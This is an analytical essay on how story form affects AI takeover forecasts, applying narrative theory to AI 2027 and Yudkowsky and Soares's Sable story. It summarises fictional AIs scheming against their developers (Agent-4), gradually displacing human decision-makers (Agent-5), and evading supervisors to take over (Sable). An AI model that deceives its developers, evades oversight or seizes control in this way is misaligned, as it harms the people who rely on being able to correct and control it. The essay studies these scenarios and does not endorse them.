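# Protagonists and decisive moments in AI takeover scenarios: how story form shapes forecasts

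## What are AI takeover scenarios, and what would it mean for a story to bend one?

An AI takeover scenario is an account of how AI systems could gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. Arguments about that possibility are usually abstract, and concern how likely it is, how fast AI might improve, and whether one developer or several would lead. Since 2021 a few forecasters have written more concrete accounts, which are histories of the coming years, with specific dates, in which companies, presidents and AI models act. The best known is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. In it, AI systems take over the research at a leading American company and set off an intelligence explosion (rapid AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research). The story has two endings, which depend on how a committee responds to signs that the newest system is working against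 its makers.

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), the editor Clara Collier told the lead author that many readers had dismissed AI 2027 as science fiction they had no reason to trust. A more careful version of the complaint is that some of what the forecasters predict may come from the story form they chose and not from what they believe. A readable story needs characters, turning points and an ending, while real change often comes from thousands of small decisions that nobody remembers making. This complaint is a claim about how particular people wrote particular texts, and it could be false.

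### How a scenario forecast differs from its neighbours

A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step account of one possible future, offered as a best guess. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded the nonprofit forecasting group AI Futures Project, set out the method in *What 2026 looks like* (2021). He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued year by year to 2026. Most authors know the ending and arrange events to reach it, so he worked forwards instead.

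Most forecasting looks nothing like this. A forecaster normally says that some event will happen by some date with some probability, and anyone can score the number later. A scenario strings many such claims together, and the probability of the whole is the product of the parts, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones came true:

P(story) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

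A story with twenty steps, each 80% likely, has about a 1% chance of happening as written. Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun, in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), that the chance of his exact scenario was extremely small, and he told Collier that scenarios complement ordinary forecasts rather than replace them. He offers a modal scenario, meaning the course of events that its author judges most likely, which may still be very unlikely.

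Dates work the same way. According to a note on the *AI 2027* website, 2027 was the authors' most likely single year for AGI (AI that matches humans across most intellectual work), while their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can come well before the median when the remaining probability is spread thinly over many later years. Readers can easily mistake the year in the title for the authors' median estimate.

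Planners use scenarios for another purpose, to test an organisation's decisions. They write a small set of contrasting futures and do not mean any of them as a prediction. The oil company Shell made the practice famous. In AI, the European think tank CFG built a set of scenarios with a systematic procedure and then took the drafts to outside experts. When readers see several futures side by side, they have less reason to treat any one of them as the author's prediction.

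These scenarios differ from ordinary fiction mostly in their aim. Kokotajlo replied to Sun that most novelists write to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he was trying to guess what will happen. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote *AI 2027* several times to make it more engaging, but by Kokotajlo's account the events remained the team's best guess. There is no good reason to doubt his sincerity, but even a sincere writer who keeps asking what would most plausibly happen next may think of a tense meeting more readily than a slow drift, because the meeting is easier to picture.

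### From a workshop to *AI 2040*

The form grew out of a two-day online workshop that Katja Grace and Kokotajlo ran in June 2021 for AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the future of AI. According to Kokotajlo's announcement, *Vignettes workshop* (2021), participants would write plausible future histories, criticise the implausible parts of one another's drafts, revise them and repeat. The histories needed no literary merit. In AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), revision continues until the objections about realism die down.

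The announcement includes two sample objections. One critic asks whether the US government wouldn't do something at that point, and the other asks why and how twenty nations would promise each other not to build a certain kind of AI. Both want to hear more about what governments decide. Writers can therefore add actors and decisions to a draft to make it more realistic, not more entertaining, and a forecast full of officials is not by itself a sign that the story form has interfered.

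Kokotajlo later told Sun that participants had interpreted the task very differently. Some, including him, wrote timelines that began in the present and attached dates to events. Many others wrote fiction about a character, something like a day in 2035 when a woman talks to her AI husband. He said his memory of the event was rusty (he first placed it in 2019), so this is only an anecdote. If he remembers correctly, participants could follow the instruction to write a future history without inventing a hero.

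*What 2026 looks like* began at that workshop and took Kokotajlo perhaps two more months of half-time work. It has almost no characters. Chip shortages come and go, hype grows and fades, AI-driven propaganda and censorship divide the internet into rival territories, and millions of conversations gradually shape how chatbots talk about their feelings. The published text stops before any takeover. Kokotajlo had an unfinished section on 2027 in which AI takes over, but he found it difficult and confusing to write and posted the rest without it. In a later comment, he described the underlying trends as the skeleton and the story as flesh on those bones.

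For *AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, he had a team of five and more than half a year of full-time work. The team again wrote period by period, then scrapped the result and started over. They drew on comments from more than 100 readers and on about 25 tabletop exercises, games in which people play officials, executives or AIs and decide moves in an imagined crisis. They say they aimed for predictive accuracy and not for any particular ending. They wrote the darker ending first, then added a more hopeful one from roughly the same premises.

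The AI Futures Project's announcement describes the group's next large work, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on the work on 9 July 2026. In *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every intellectual task, from 2030 to 2040. Alexander calls the work a wish list in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). A recommendation has to be addressed to someone who could carry it out, so the prominence of two governments in *AI 2040* is weak evidence about how stories affect forecasts.

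### Actors, moments and slow change

A protagonist is a person, institution or AI whose choices the writer follows and treats as causes. The President in *AI 2027* is a protagonist when he considers nationalising the leading company and decides to hold off.

A collective actor is a company, state or group of AI copies that the writer treats as if it had one mind. "Agent-4" in the same scenario is 300,000 running copies of a single model, which the authors describe as thinking, wanting and scheming. They defend this in a note, arguing that the copies are far more alike, and far less divided into factions, than the members of any human organisation.

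A decisive moment is a single event, such as a vote or a leak, that changes the story's outcome. In *AI 2027*, a whistleblower leaks a memo about Agent-4 to the *New York Times*, and the government responds by setting up a committee to oversee the company.

The opposite is a diffuse process, in which many small actions add up to a change with no single author, place or date. Donald Hobson, a reader, posted an example under Kokotajlo's announcement on the forum LessWrong. In his sketch, AI makes persuasive ideologies easy to produce, universities fill with ideologues, neighbours fight small civil wars, and the capacity for scientific breakthroughs fades for many years. No one in it makes a decision that the rest depends on. The sketch is easy to understand, but few people would read a forty-page version.

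That last difficulty is a narrative demand, a pressure on content that comes from the needs of a story and not from the evidence. For example, a writer gives in to a narrative demand by merging a dozen regulators into one worried official because readers cannot keep track of that many.

### When a change counts as bending

Bending is a change to a forecast's content that its author, with the same beliefs, would not have made in a non-narrative format. To identify it, comparing a scenario with a plain dated outline by the same author, with one path, one date for each step, and no scenes, is fairer than comparing it with a table of probabilities. Every scenario looks bent beside a table, because a table contains no single course of events. Anything that would also appear in the outline comes from the decision to describe a single future, not from the story form.

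A story can alter a forecast in four ways. The notes to *AI 2027*, which a user named Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, contain clear examples of most of them.

- Leaving things out. The authors expect the leading company, which they call OpenBrain, to release models more often than they show, and they skip the minor releases for brevity.
- Shortening a sequence. A writer might fold two months of briefings, drafts and phone calls into one afternoon's meeting.
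- Giving a process a face. A single fictional Chinese company, "DeepCent", stands in for DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others.
- Adding a specific event. The US military hires OpenBrain through a particular type of contract, although the authors are "not at all confident" that it is the likeliest type and picked one to be concrete.

None of these four examples matters much. The military could use another contract, and OpenBrain could release three more models, without changing anything later in the plot. It is also unclear whether the DeepCent change was made for the story's sake, because the authors say they did not want to single out a real firm. A change deserves attention when it alters who decides, when they decide, or how the story ends.

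In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gives readers a single company to follow. Its American rivals trail it by three to nine months, so a committee attached to one company can settle a great deal. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only one month behind. A pause at one company would presumably settle much less in that world. But the reason given for the revision was the state of the real industry at the start of 2026, when several companies were competing for the lead. The revision therefore reflects a changed view of the world, and it doesn't show whether the earlier choice of a single front-runner was a concession to readers.

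The discovery of Agent-4's disloyalty is a harder case. Without it there is no memo, no leak and no committee, so it affects who decides, when, and how things end. AI 2027 says in a note that it is "very plausible" that such scheming would go undetected. This doesn't quite amount to an admission of bending, because a person can think an outcome very plausible and still think the alternative somewhat likelier. The same note also describes the fictional company, with its level of effort and expertise, as its authors' best guess. To call the discovery bending, one would have to show that the same people would have let Agent-4 go uncaught in a bare outline.

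Nobody can run that comparison directly. The nearest substitutes are the authors' drafts, footnotes, interviews and publications in other formats. *AI 2027* has separate supplements that give probability distributions for when AI will automate programming and how fast progress will go afterwards. There is less evidence for the politics. Sun pointed out to Kokotajlo that the detailed forecasts covered computing power and timelines, while much of the plot depended on political choices. Kokotajlo replied that the team had asked people in Washington, that nobody knew, and that they had picked a best guess and moved on. So there is no plain forecast to check against the story's decisions by presidents and committees, where a story's influence would be hardest to rule out.

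Story form may push forecasters towards actors and votes and away from diffuse processes. Whether it does so is a separate question from how much it changes the content of their forecasts. For example, a writer might include a committee purely because the scene works, and would have predicted the same ending in the same year without it.

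## Why do stories favour actors and turning points over gradual change?

Whether the story form pushes forecasters towards actors and votes depends partly on how stories work in general, which people have debated since the fourth century BC. In *Poetics*, Aristotle ranks plot first among the parts of a tragedy and character second. He writes that a tragedy imitates an action, and imitates people mainly for the sake of that action.

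For Aristotle, the events of a single plot must form a whole, connected so closely that moving or removing any of them would damage the rest. Events don't form one plot just because they happen to the same man, since many unconnected things happen to a man. Aristotle contrasts plots of this kind, where a poet can leave out unconnected events, with histories, which have to cover whatever happened in a period. The Greeks fought a sea battle at Salamis and another battle in Sicily at about the same time, and a historian has to report both even though they led to no common result.

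Aristotle also prefers plots with a reversal, in which the action changes to its opposite. For example, a messenger tries to relieve Oedipus of his fears about his mother and instead reveals who Oedipus is. According to the commentary in Hubbard's 1972 edition of the *Poetics*, Aristotle prefers such plots because a predictable one, however truthful, cannot give an audience the pleasure of sudden realisation.

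Stories favour surprising events, which is awkward for anyone writing a modal scenario, since the most likely next event is usually the one readers expect. *Event and Eventfulness* (2013), an entry in a handbook of narrative theory, distinguishes any change of state from an event in a stronger sense, which readers find relevant, unexpected and unusual. Another quarter of rising software sales is a change of state but not an event in the stronger sense. Aristotle also wants surprise, but he requires the reversal to follow from earlier events by probability or necessity. He thinks a poet should tell what could happen, whereas a historian tells what did. A scenario forecaster could accept both rules.

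### Events that open alternatives

In 1966 the French theorist Claude Bremond described the smallest unit of plot as a process in three stages. A possibility opens, somebody acts on it or fails to, and the act succeeds or fails. He was correcting the Russian folklorist Vladimir Propp, who had listed the events of folktales in a fixed order, so that a fight with the villain always led to victory. Bremond pointed out that a hero who fights may lose, and he treated plot as a series of moments at which more than one outcome is possible.

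In an essay from *Image-Music-Text*, Roland Barthes calls turning points cardinal functions, meaning events that open, continue or close an alternative with consequences for the rest of the story. In his James Bond example, the story depends on whether Bond answers a ringing telephone. Between the ring and the answer, the writer can add any number of small actions, such as Bond walking to the desk or putting down his cigarette, without affecting the alternative. Barthes calls these fillers catalysers. An event as trivial as a phone call can be a cardinal function because the definition depends on risk rather than size.

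The American critic Seymour Chatman, in *Story and Discourse* (1978), gave the two kinds of event new names, kernels and satellites. A kernel is a branching point where the action must take one of two or more paths, as when Huck Finn can stay at home or set off down the river. Deleting a kernel breaks the logic of the plot. A satellite only works out a choice a character has already made, so cutting it makes the story poorer but leaves the plot intact. Chatman draws the kernels along a vertical line, with slanting lines for the paths not taken. The committee vote that separates the two endings of *AI 2027* is a kernel in his sense.

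Chatman calls the kernels a skeleton and the satellites its flesh. Kokotajlo used the same image for *What 2026 looks like*, but for him the skeleton was the underlying trends and the story was the flesh. His forecast depends on the trends, and particular events could turn out differently without undermining it much. In Chatman's scheme, a trend cannot be a kernel because it never presents a choice between two paths. A writer who builds a plot from kernels will therefore tend to leave gradual change in the background, even if she thinks it matters most.

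Kernels are also easier to recognise afterwards. The critic Jonathan Culler objected that Chatman had identified the kernels of James Joyce's story "Eveline" only after reading to the end. A young woman sits at a window, which could be an idle detail or the start of a decision, depending on what she does later. Chatman accepts the point, though he thinks readers agree easily enough about which events are kernels. Historians know what came after a meeting, but a forecaster who calls a future meeting decisive has to supply the consequences. Kokotajlo's method of writing one period at a time reduces this problem somewhat, because he doesn't start from an ending. But the *AI 2027* team scrapped their first version, so they had already seen one way events could turn out when they wrote another.

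Barthes also worried that readers confuse sequence with cause. Cardinal functions follow one another both in time and in logic, and readers easily take what comes later as an effect of what came before. He suggests that narrative may be a systematic application of the fallacy of *post hoc, ergo propter hoc* ("after this, therefore because of this"). *Narrative Performance and the 'Taboo on Causal Inference'* (2022) likewise links storytelling to causal inferences, both from one episode to the next and across a whole pattern of events. But Aristotle had already insisted on the difference between an event that happens because of another and one that merely comes after it, and a careful writer can avoid confusing them by stating the cause.

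Critics who check a draft for plausibility may miss familiar story patterns. Chatman reports the structuralist view that readers' sense of what is likely comes largely from earlier texts, including the unwritten rules of how people behave. An author needs to explain only the acts that break those expectations. In the AI Impacts workshop, critics objected to a draft until it seemed realistic. Such critics will notice a government that sits idle during a crisis, but they may be slower to question a chain of events that feels natural because they know it from thrillers.

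### Causes that nobody intends

The American sociologist Charles Tilly made a broader complaint, about explanations of real social change. In a chapter called "The Trouble with Stories", he described how to construct what he called a standard story. The storyteller chooses a small number of characters, limits the time and place in which they meet, and treats them as independent and self-motivated. Everything that happens, apart from accidents, then follows directly from what the characters do. Tilly allowed the characters to be churches, states and social classes as well as people.

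Tilly thought few important social processes work this way. Their causes are often indirect, incremental, collective or unintended, and some act through the physical environment. *Tilly on moving through history* (2016) quotes his remark, from another essay, that "narrative is the friend of communication, the enemy of explanation".

Tilly's own work on European states gives an example. As Castañeda (2009) summarises it in *Charles Tilly*, monarchs fought one another for colonies and trade and urgently needed money for their wars, so governments developed ways to collect taxes, count people and keep accounts. Strong nation-states were to some extent an accidental result. The kings' plans have effects in this account, but no king planned the nation-state. A novelist could easily write a scene in which a king decides to found one, but it would get the cause wrong.

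Turning points can be real and still explain little by themselves. *Tilly on moving through history* uses the 1965 civil rights march from Selma as an example. The march was enormously important, but an account of what its organisers and marchers decided would leave out the previous fifty years of race, economics and politics in the United States, and so would not explain why so many people were ready to march.

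In his later books, according to Castañeda, Tilly still preferred what he called "superior stories" to purely technical explanations, and used "analytical narratives", which summarise a country's history to pick out mechanisms that recur elsewhere. He objected to the standard story form, and forecasters can depart from it by including causes in their scenarios that none of the characters intend or notice.

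### Patterns with nobody in charge

H. Porter Abbott, a literary theorist, considered a harder case, emergent behaviour, in "Narrative and Emergent Behavior" (2008). Emergent behaviour is an ordered pattern that many interacting parts produce without aiming at it, such as the flocking of birds. *Emergent Emergencies in Complex Ecosystems*, an essay on the novel *Jurassic Park*, explains his argument in terms of two levels. On the lower level, agents follow fairly simple rules and keep reacting to one another, but there are too many of them for anyone to follow at once. The upper level has a visible pattern but no agent. A storyteller can follow one bird or describe the flock, but how the birds produce the flock falls between the two levels, in what Abbott calls a "narrative blank".

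When nobody controls a process, people tend to imagine that someone does. Abbott calls the result "the narrative of centralized control", in which some guiding entity directs the mass. McAllister, in *The Rhetoric of Emergence in Narrative*, gives the example of intelligent design, which adds a designer to explain what evolution produces without one.

Biologists have also mistaken a collective process for the work of a single actor. The cells of the slime mould *Dictyostelium* live separately, but can gather and behave as one organism when they face starvation. The cells organise this themselves, but many researchers believed that a special "pacemaker" cell started and directed the gathering. Evelyn Fox Keller, who worked on the problem in the late 1960s, later recalled that they embraced the idea because it felt so natural, although there was convincing evidence against it.

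The slime mould case shows how strong the habit of looking for a controller is, but it is poor evidence that story form distorts forecasts, because the biologists were writing scientific papers, not stories. If people look for a controller whenever they explain something, a forecaster will also put one into a bare outline, and removing the story would not correct the mistake.

Abbott's conclusion that emergence "defies the formal structure of narrative" is also disputed. McAllister counters it with the work of David Herman, who grants that narratives suit human-scale events best but argues that they can still give access to much larger structures through techniques such as allegory and imagined alternatives. Much of what AI forecasters write about is also not emergent in Abbott's sense. Unlike a slime mould, an AI company has executives who can give orders. Abbott's argument applies better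 to the spread of a technology through an economy, or to many AI systems reacting to one another.

### Does a story need people in it?

The answer depends partly on the definition of narrative, and Sternberg, in *Narrativity*, complains that theorists are nowhere near a consensus on one. H. Porter Abbott's textbook chapter, *Defining narrative*, treats narrative as the representation of events, which would include an account of a glacier's retreat. Bremond also required that the events matter to human beings, but he allowed that people might merely undergo them. A story about a village slowly losing its water would therefore qualify, even with no villain. Abbott's handbook entry, *Narrativity* (2011), distinguishes whether a text is a narrative from how narrative it is. The glacier account meets Abbott's definition, even though few readers would stay with it for long.

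Philosophers of history have defended narrative as a way of explaining things, and their accounts also manage without persons. Arthur Danto reduced narrative explanation to three statements about a subject x:

1. x is F at time t₁.
2. H happens to x at time t₂.
3. x is G at time t₃.

The first and third statements describe a change, and the second explains it. The subject has to exist throughout, but it doesn't have to want anything, so it can be a king or a car that a lorry dents.

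Noël Carroll added the requirement that an earlier event in a narrative be a causally necessary part of the conditions for a later one, though it need not be enough to bring the later one about. This partly answers Barthes, because a reader who infers such a connection commits no fallacy if the earlier event really was necessary. In a diffuse process, though, often no single event is necessary. The outcome depends on enough events of a certain kind happening, so a narrator has to treat them all as one thing.

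Louis Mink defended narrative on different grounds. He argued that it lets people grasp many events as a whole, which he regarded as a form of understanding in its own right rather than an immature kind of science. He also saw that two histories can consist entirely of true sentences and still disagree about what happened, because each historian has arranged the facts differently. Scenarios have the same problem, since someone can estimate the probability of every step without checking whether the author picked the right actors to follow.

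In *Time and Narrative*, Paul Ricoeur argued that a history can do without individual heroes because nations, classes and civilisations can serve as "quasi-characters", filling the role that persons fill in a novel. He thought historians were entitled to write this way because these groups are made up of people, so a statement about a nation refers indirectly to its members. His hardest case was Fernand Braudel's history of the sixteenth-century Mediterranean, which is mostly about geography and slow economic change. Ricoeur found a plot there too, in which the Mediterranean is the hero and gradually loses its central place in the world. Even so, Braudel devoted the last part of the book to politics and war, and ended it with the death of a king.

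In the second volume, *La configuration du temps dans le récit de fiction*, Ricoeur reserves the word "fiction" for literary works that, unlike historical narrative, do not aim to be true. Putting events into a plot is therefore not the same as making them up. This distinction could be used to defend *AI 2027*, which arranges events into a plot while trying to guess correctly.

Ricoeur and Tilly disagree about collective actors. Tilly's objection to "self-motivated actors" explicitly covers groups and societies, so it still applies when a writer replaces a president with a nation that deliberates and decides like a president. Ricoeur's defence works only where a writer could trace the collective's actions to its members and say roughly who did what. Readers usually cannot tell whether "China decides to slow down" stands for a sequence of memos and meetings that the writer has thought through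 or for nothing in particular.

The central subject of a story can also be a variable. The sociologist Andrew Abbott, in *Against Narrative*, describes standard quantitative research as telling "narratives" of variables. Carrigan (2023), in *The role of stories in sociological explanation*, quotes Abbott's distinction between stories that follow a central subject and stories that chronicle how such a subject comes into being. An account of how a company gradually became powerful enough to matter would be the second kind.

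So a narrative needs something that changes, but this need not be a person or even anything that acts. The complaint then reduces to a claim about degree, that writers who want to hold readers for forty pages will find a character with a choice to make more useful than a rising curve. That is much weaker than Abbott's claim about emergence, but more relevant to forecasters, who want people to finish reading.

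Scenario authors can also rely on these philosophers only to a limited extent, because Danto and his successors were defending accounts of the past. In *When do stories work?*, Gelman and Basbøll (2014) argue that a story can help to test a theory in social science if it is anomalous, meaning that existing models do not explain it well, and immutable, meaning that its details are too well established to be altered to fit the theory. Details about 2029 are not immutable, since the author can change any that cause problems. A scenario can usefully show how several causes might fit together, but it is not evidence that they will.

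### One change, told twice

Suppose a clinic manager in a group of nine hospitals spends £4,000 on software that schedules appointments. She needs nobody's permission, because the group requires approval only for purchases above £10,000. Other departments buy rostering and stock-control software from the same supplier, since programs that share data cost less to set up. Over four years, staff make 412 such purchases at an average of £6,000 each, about £2.5 million in total. The clerks who knew how to draw up rosters by hand retire, and the group doesn't replace them. In the fifth year, the system fails for two days. The hospitals cancel 3,000 appointments, and managers discover that they can no longer run the group without it.

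The same change can also be told as the story of one meeting. On 14 October, nine directors meet to decide whether a single automated system should run every hospital in the group. The finance director promises large savings. The chief nurse warns that if the system fails, nobody will know how to take over. The other six directors split evenly, and the chair, who has promised the bank a balanced budget, breaks the tie by voting yes. Four years later the system fails for two days, and the hospitals cancel 3,000 appointments.

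The second version is easier to remember. It adds several things that were not in the first:

- a date on which the dependence began
- a person who caused it, with a motive
- a warning, which means that the directors knew the risk
- a near miss, since one different vote would have prevented everything

It also loses some things:

- the £10,000 rule, which explains why nobody ever looked at the total
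- the way each purchase made the next one cheaper to set up
- the retirements, which made the change hard to reverse
- the fact that every purchase was sensible when somebody made it

In the first version, the hospitals still end up dependent if any one of the 412 purchases is removed, so by Chatman's deletion test every purchase is a satellite and the sequence has no kernel. The vote in the second version is a kernel, because the plot doesn't work without it. The vote also makes it look as if the outcome could easily have gone either way, when in the first version it was close to inevitable once the prices and the approval rule were in place. A reader who wanted to prevent this kind of dependence would learn from the first version to keep a running total of small purchases, and from the second to lobby the chair.

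A forecaster who believed the first version but published the second would be seriously bending her forecast, because the second changes who decides and when. But if she believed that hospital boards settle such matters in a single meeting, the second version would be her forecast. Readers cannot tell from the text alone which version she believed.

The choice wasn't necessary to tell a story, either. The first version is a narrative by Danto's definition, though a dry one. A writer who needed a scene could set it in the fifth year, after the failure. The directors vote seven to two to drop the supplier, and the clinic manager then explains to them, purchase by purchase, why they can't. That scene adds people, a date and some suspense without changing the causes.

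## Who and what do the best-known AI takeover stories put on stage?

The hospital story identifies the finance director, the chief nurse and the chair only by their offices, yet readers can easily follow the vote. Critics of AI takeover scenarios often assume that such stories rely on named characters, as thrillers do. We can test that assumption against four well-known texts: *AI 2027*, the same group's *AI 2040*, the story about an AI called Sable in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025).

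To compare the four stories fairly, this section counts an actor only if it makes a choice that affects later events in the plot. Peter Thiel gets a flying car in 2029 in *AI 2027*, but he isn't an actor by this rule. The decisive moment is the point where the story splits into different outcomes. In a story with a single outcome, it is the event after which no human choice changes the ending. The decider is whoever makes the choice at that point.

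### Offices, companies and copies

*AI 2027* names none of its human characters. The people whose choices matter most are the American President and Vice President, the General Secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, OpenBrain's chief executive and a whistleblower. The story briefly describes what some of them think and want. The General Secretary has long dreamed of a China that makes physical goods, and he distrusts software companies. In mid-2026 the hawks in his party finally persuade him to start nationalising AI research. One phrase reveals something of the chief executive's thinking, when he "feigns neutrality" between worried researchers and their opponents.

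The President comes closest to a character in the ordinary sense. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains of flourishes that remind him of a thriller. His example is a passage in which the President, who is used to flatterers betraying him later, wonders whether the AIs are doing the same. It is the most novelistic passage in the scenario, but OpenBrain assures the President that its systems are obedient, and the race with China goes on. In Chatman's terms, the President's worry is a satellite, because it could be cut without changing either ending.

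The whistleblower matters far more but gets a single sentence, with no motive, job or later fate. Readers even have a reason to expect no leak. In May 2027, five months before it happens, the government requires security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models, and people sympathetic to AI safety lose their posts or their influence because they might talk.

Collective actors carry out most of the remaining action. OpenBrain trains models and decides whom to tell about them. The Chinese leadership orders its spies to steal Agent-2, the White House orders cyberattacks in return, and Congress issues subpoenas. The public is also a collective actor, because its anger pushes officials towards tighter control of the company.

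The AIs in AI 2027 make two of the story's most important discoveries. A copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic notices the Chinese theft, and Agent-3 finds the first signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. Agent-4 gets a longer psychological portrait than any human. It likes succeeding at tasks and driving AI progress, and it treats everything else as an annoying constraint, much as a chief executive might treat regulations. AI 2027 introduces this portrait with the words "At the risk of anthropomorphizing". In an earlier note, it invites sceptical readers to replace "understands" with "behaves as if it understands" throughout.

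The LessWrong essay *AI 2027 as sci fi* compares the scenario with the future histories of Olaf Stapledon: "minimal characters, maximal scope". Stapledon was a British novelist whose *Last and First Men* (1930) follows humanity for two billion years with hardly any individuals in it. The essay counts only the United States, China, their leading companies and the AIs as named characters. That is accurate, but the President and the General Secretary, who are identified only by office, also make decisions that shape the plot. The comparison is also weaker on pace, because Stapledon can pass over a million years in a paragraph, while *AI 2027* slows down in the autumn of 2027 to follow the arguments put to one committee.

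### From a memo to a vote

OpenBrain's leaders face their first choice in September 2027, before the public knows anything. Human researchers have collected Agent-3's findings in a memo, and in a series of tense meetings the safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4 until it understands what is going on. The leaders are interested, but they carry on because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

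In October the memo reaches the *New York Times*. Legislators turn on OpenBrain, European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI, and several countries, including China, call for a pause. The White House, already nervous, worries that the AI may be disloyal, that the company has become too powerful, and that people are losing their jobs. It considers replacing the chief executive but backs off after employees protest. Instead it expands its contract with OpenBrain to create the Oversight Committee, on which several government employees sit alongside the company's leaders.

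The concerned researchers ask the committee to end all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's lead, unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. As a compromise, the chief executive proposes more safety training and closer monitoring for Agent-4 while research continues at almost full speed.

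The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in 2030 an AI descended from it kills nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, and humanity survives.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. If one member switched sides, the vote would be tied, and *AI 2027* gives no rule for ties. If two switched, the vote would be 6–4 for slowing down, as in the slowdown ending. The difference between extinction and survival is therefore two votes out of ten, and readers never learn whose votes they are. *AI 2027* does not divide the ten votes between company and government, or describe anyone changing their mind.

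They do attribute the vote to slow down to "immense public pressure as well as their own fears of misalignment". Misalignment means that an AI's goals differ from those its developers intended. The race ending has no matching sentence, although the arguments about weak evidence and Chinese competition come immediately before it. But the public pressure exists in both endings. Before the story divides, 20% of Americans already name AI as the country's most important problem, and a note in the slowdown ending gives the same figure. Public pressure makes the vote to slow down believable, but it doesn't explain why the same committee votes the other way in the race ending.

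A close vote can still be the result of many gradual influences. Suppose, as a toy model, that ten members decide independently and each has a 50% chance of voting to slow down. The chance of a majority for slowing down is then about 38%, the chance of a majority for continuing is the same, and the chance of a tie is 25%. Now suppose that months of news, protests and conversations with worried colleagues raise each member's chance to 60%. The chance of a majority for slowing down rises to 63% and the chance of a majority for continuing falls to 17%, without any member needing a dramatic change of heart.

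A forecaster could therefore think that gradual shifts in opinion settle such questions and still write a 6–4 vote. The toy model also shows that, to judge the forecast, a reader would need to know how likely such a committee is to slow down under that much pressure. A single 6–4 vote doesn't show this, since it could be a typical result or a fluke.

### What the vote leaves open

Readers can disagree about the turning point of *AI 2027*. *AI 2027 as sci fi* identifies it as the leak, and treats a later bargain between the American and Chinese AIs as the climax of the race ending. The leak is a reasonable choice, because without it there would be no committee to vote. The vote is a better choice under the rule above only because *AI 2027* places its fork there.

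Even in the race ending, humanity has another chance after the vote. In November the General Secretary, frightened by his experts' warnings about misalignment, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. Most Americans favour negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while the country is winning, and he nods. AI 2027 calls December 2027 "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future. By that account, people could still have changed course for about two months after the vote. One of the choices in those months was the President's alone, so the committee is less solely responsible for the ending than the story's layout suggests.

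Much of what follows is gradual. Agent-5, the successor that Agent-4 designs, becomes an adviser to senior officials. Almost everyone with access uses it for hours every day, and people who refuse lose ground to rivals who don't. By mid-2028 the authorities nearly always accept its recommendations. They still formally approve each major decision, but nobody votes on handing over the government. A note on the scenario's first page contains a smaller example of this shift, the prediction that people will at first be reluctant to let AI agents buy things unsupervised but will come to treat small automatic purchases as normal. The gradual handover resembles the hospital group's 412 software purchases more than its board meeting.

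The slowdown ending needs much more to go right. The vote leads OpenBrain to lock the memory that Agent-4's copies share, without shutting Agent-4 down, and outside researchers then help the company catch the copies lying. Later, the heads of the rival American companies agree to merge their projects into OpenBrain rather than go to court. Several powerful people fantasise about using the AIs to take over the world, but hold back because they have scruples or don't trust their allies. In April 2028 the researchers still can't be sure that Safer-4, the new superintelligence, shares the goals they tried to give it, but they go ahead because DeepCent is close behind.

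So the vote to slow down is a necessary part of the conditions for survival, in Noël Carroll's sense, but far from sufficient. The survivors' world in the slowdown ending is also seriously flawed, because a tiny group controls the AIs and even the richest tycoons rank below it. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, describe the two endings of *AI 2027* as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

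### Sable and U3

The other two takeover stories have no committee. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, argue that building superintelligence with current methods will cause human extinction. The middle part of the book illustrates this argument with a story. According to SuperSummary's study guide, the story begins in the near future, in a chapter titled "Realization", as a company called Galvanic finishes training an advanced reasoning model named Sable.

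Galvanic and Sable are the two main actors, and Sable, the AI, makes most of the choices. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, a page on the book's website, the authors explain that they gave Galvanic precautions such as AI supervisors "to provide a challenge to Sable". The humans are thus obstacles to the AI's aim, whereas in a conventional thriller they would be the heroes and the AI would be the obstacle.

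Sable is also easy to follow as a single character. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares the book with a video retelling. In the book, Sable has a long-term memory rather like a person's and performs better the more machines it runs on. Readers can therefore treat thousands of machines as one continuing mind that learns from its past. The video leaves out the memory, both for simplicity and to show that a more capable version of existing technology might be dangerous enough.

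By the rule for stories with one ending, the decisive moment comes when Sable begins to evade Galvanic's constraints, and Sable is the decider. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* attaches little importance to the particular route Sable takes. It says that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and that the story could then have jumped from the opening of Chapter 7 to the events of Chapter 9. By that account, most of the events in between are satellites, and the plot could lose nearly any of them because, on this view, the outcome follows from building the machine. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, a change of two votes saves the human species.

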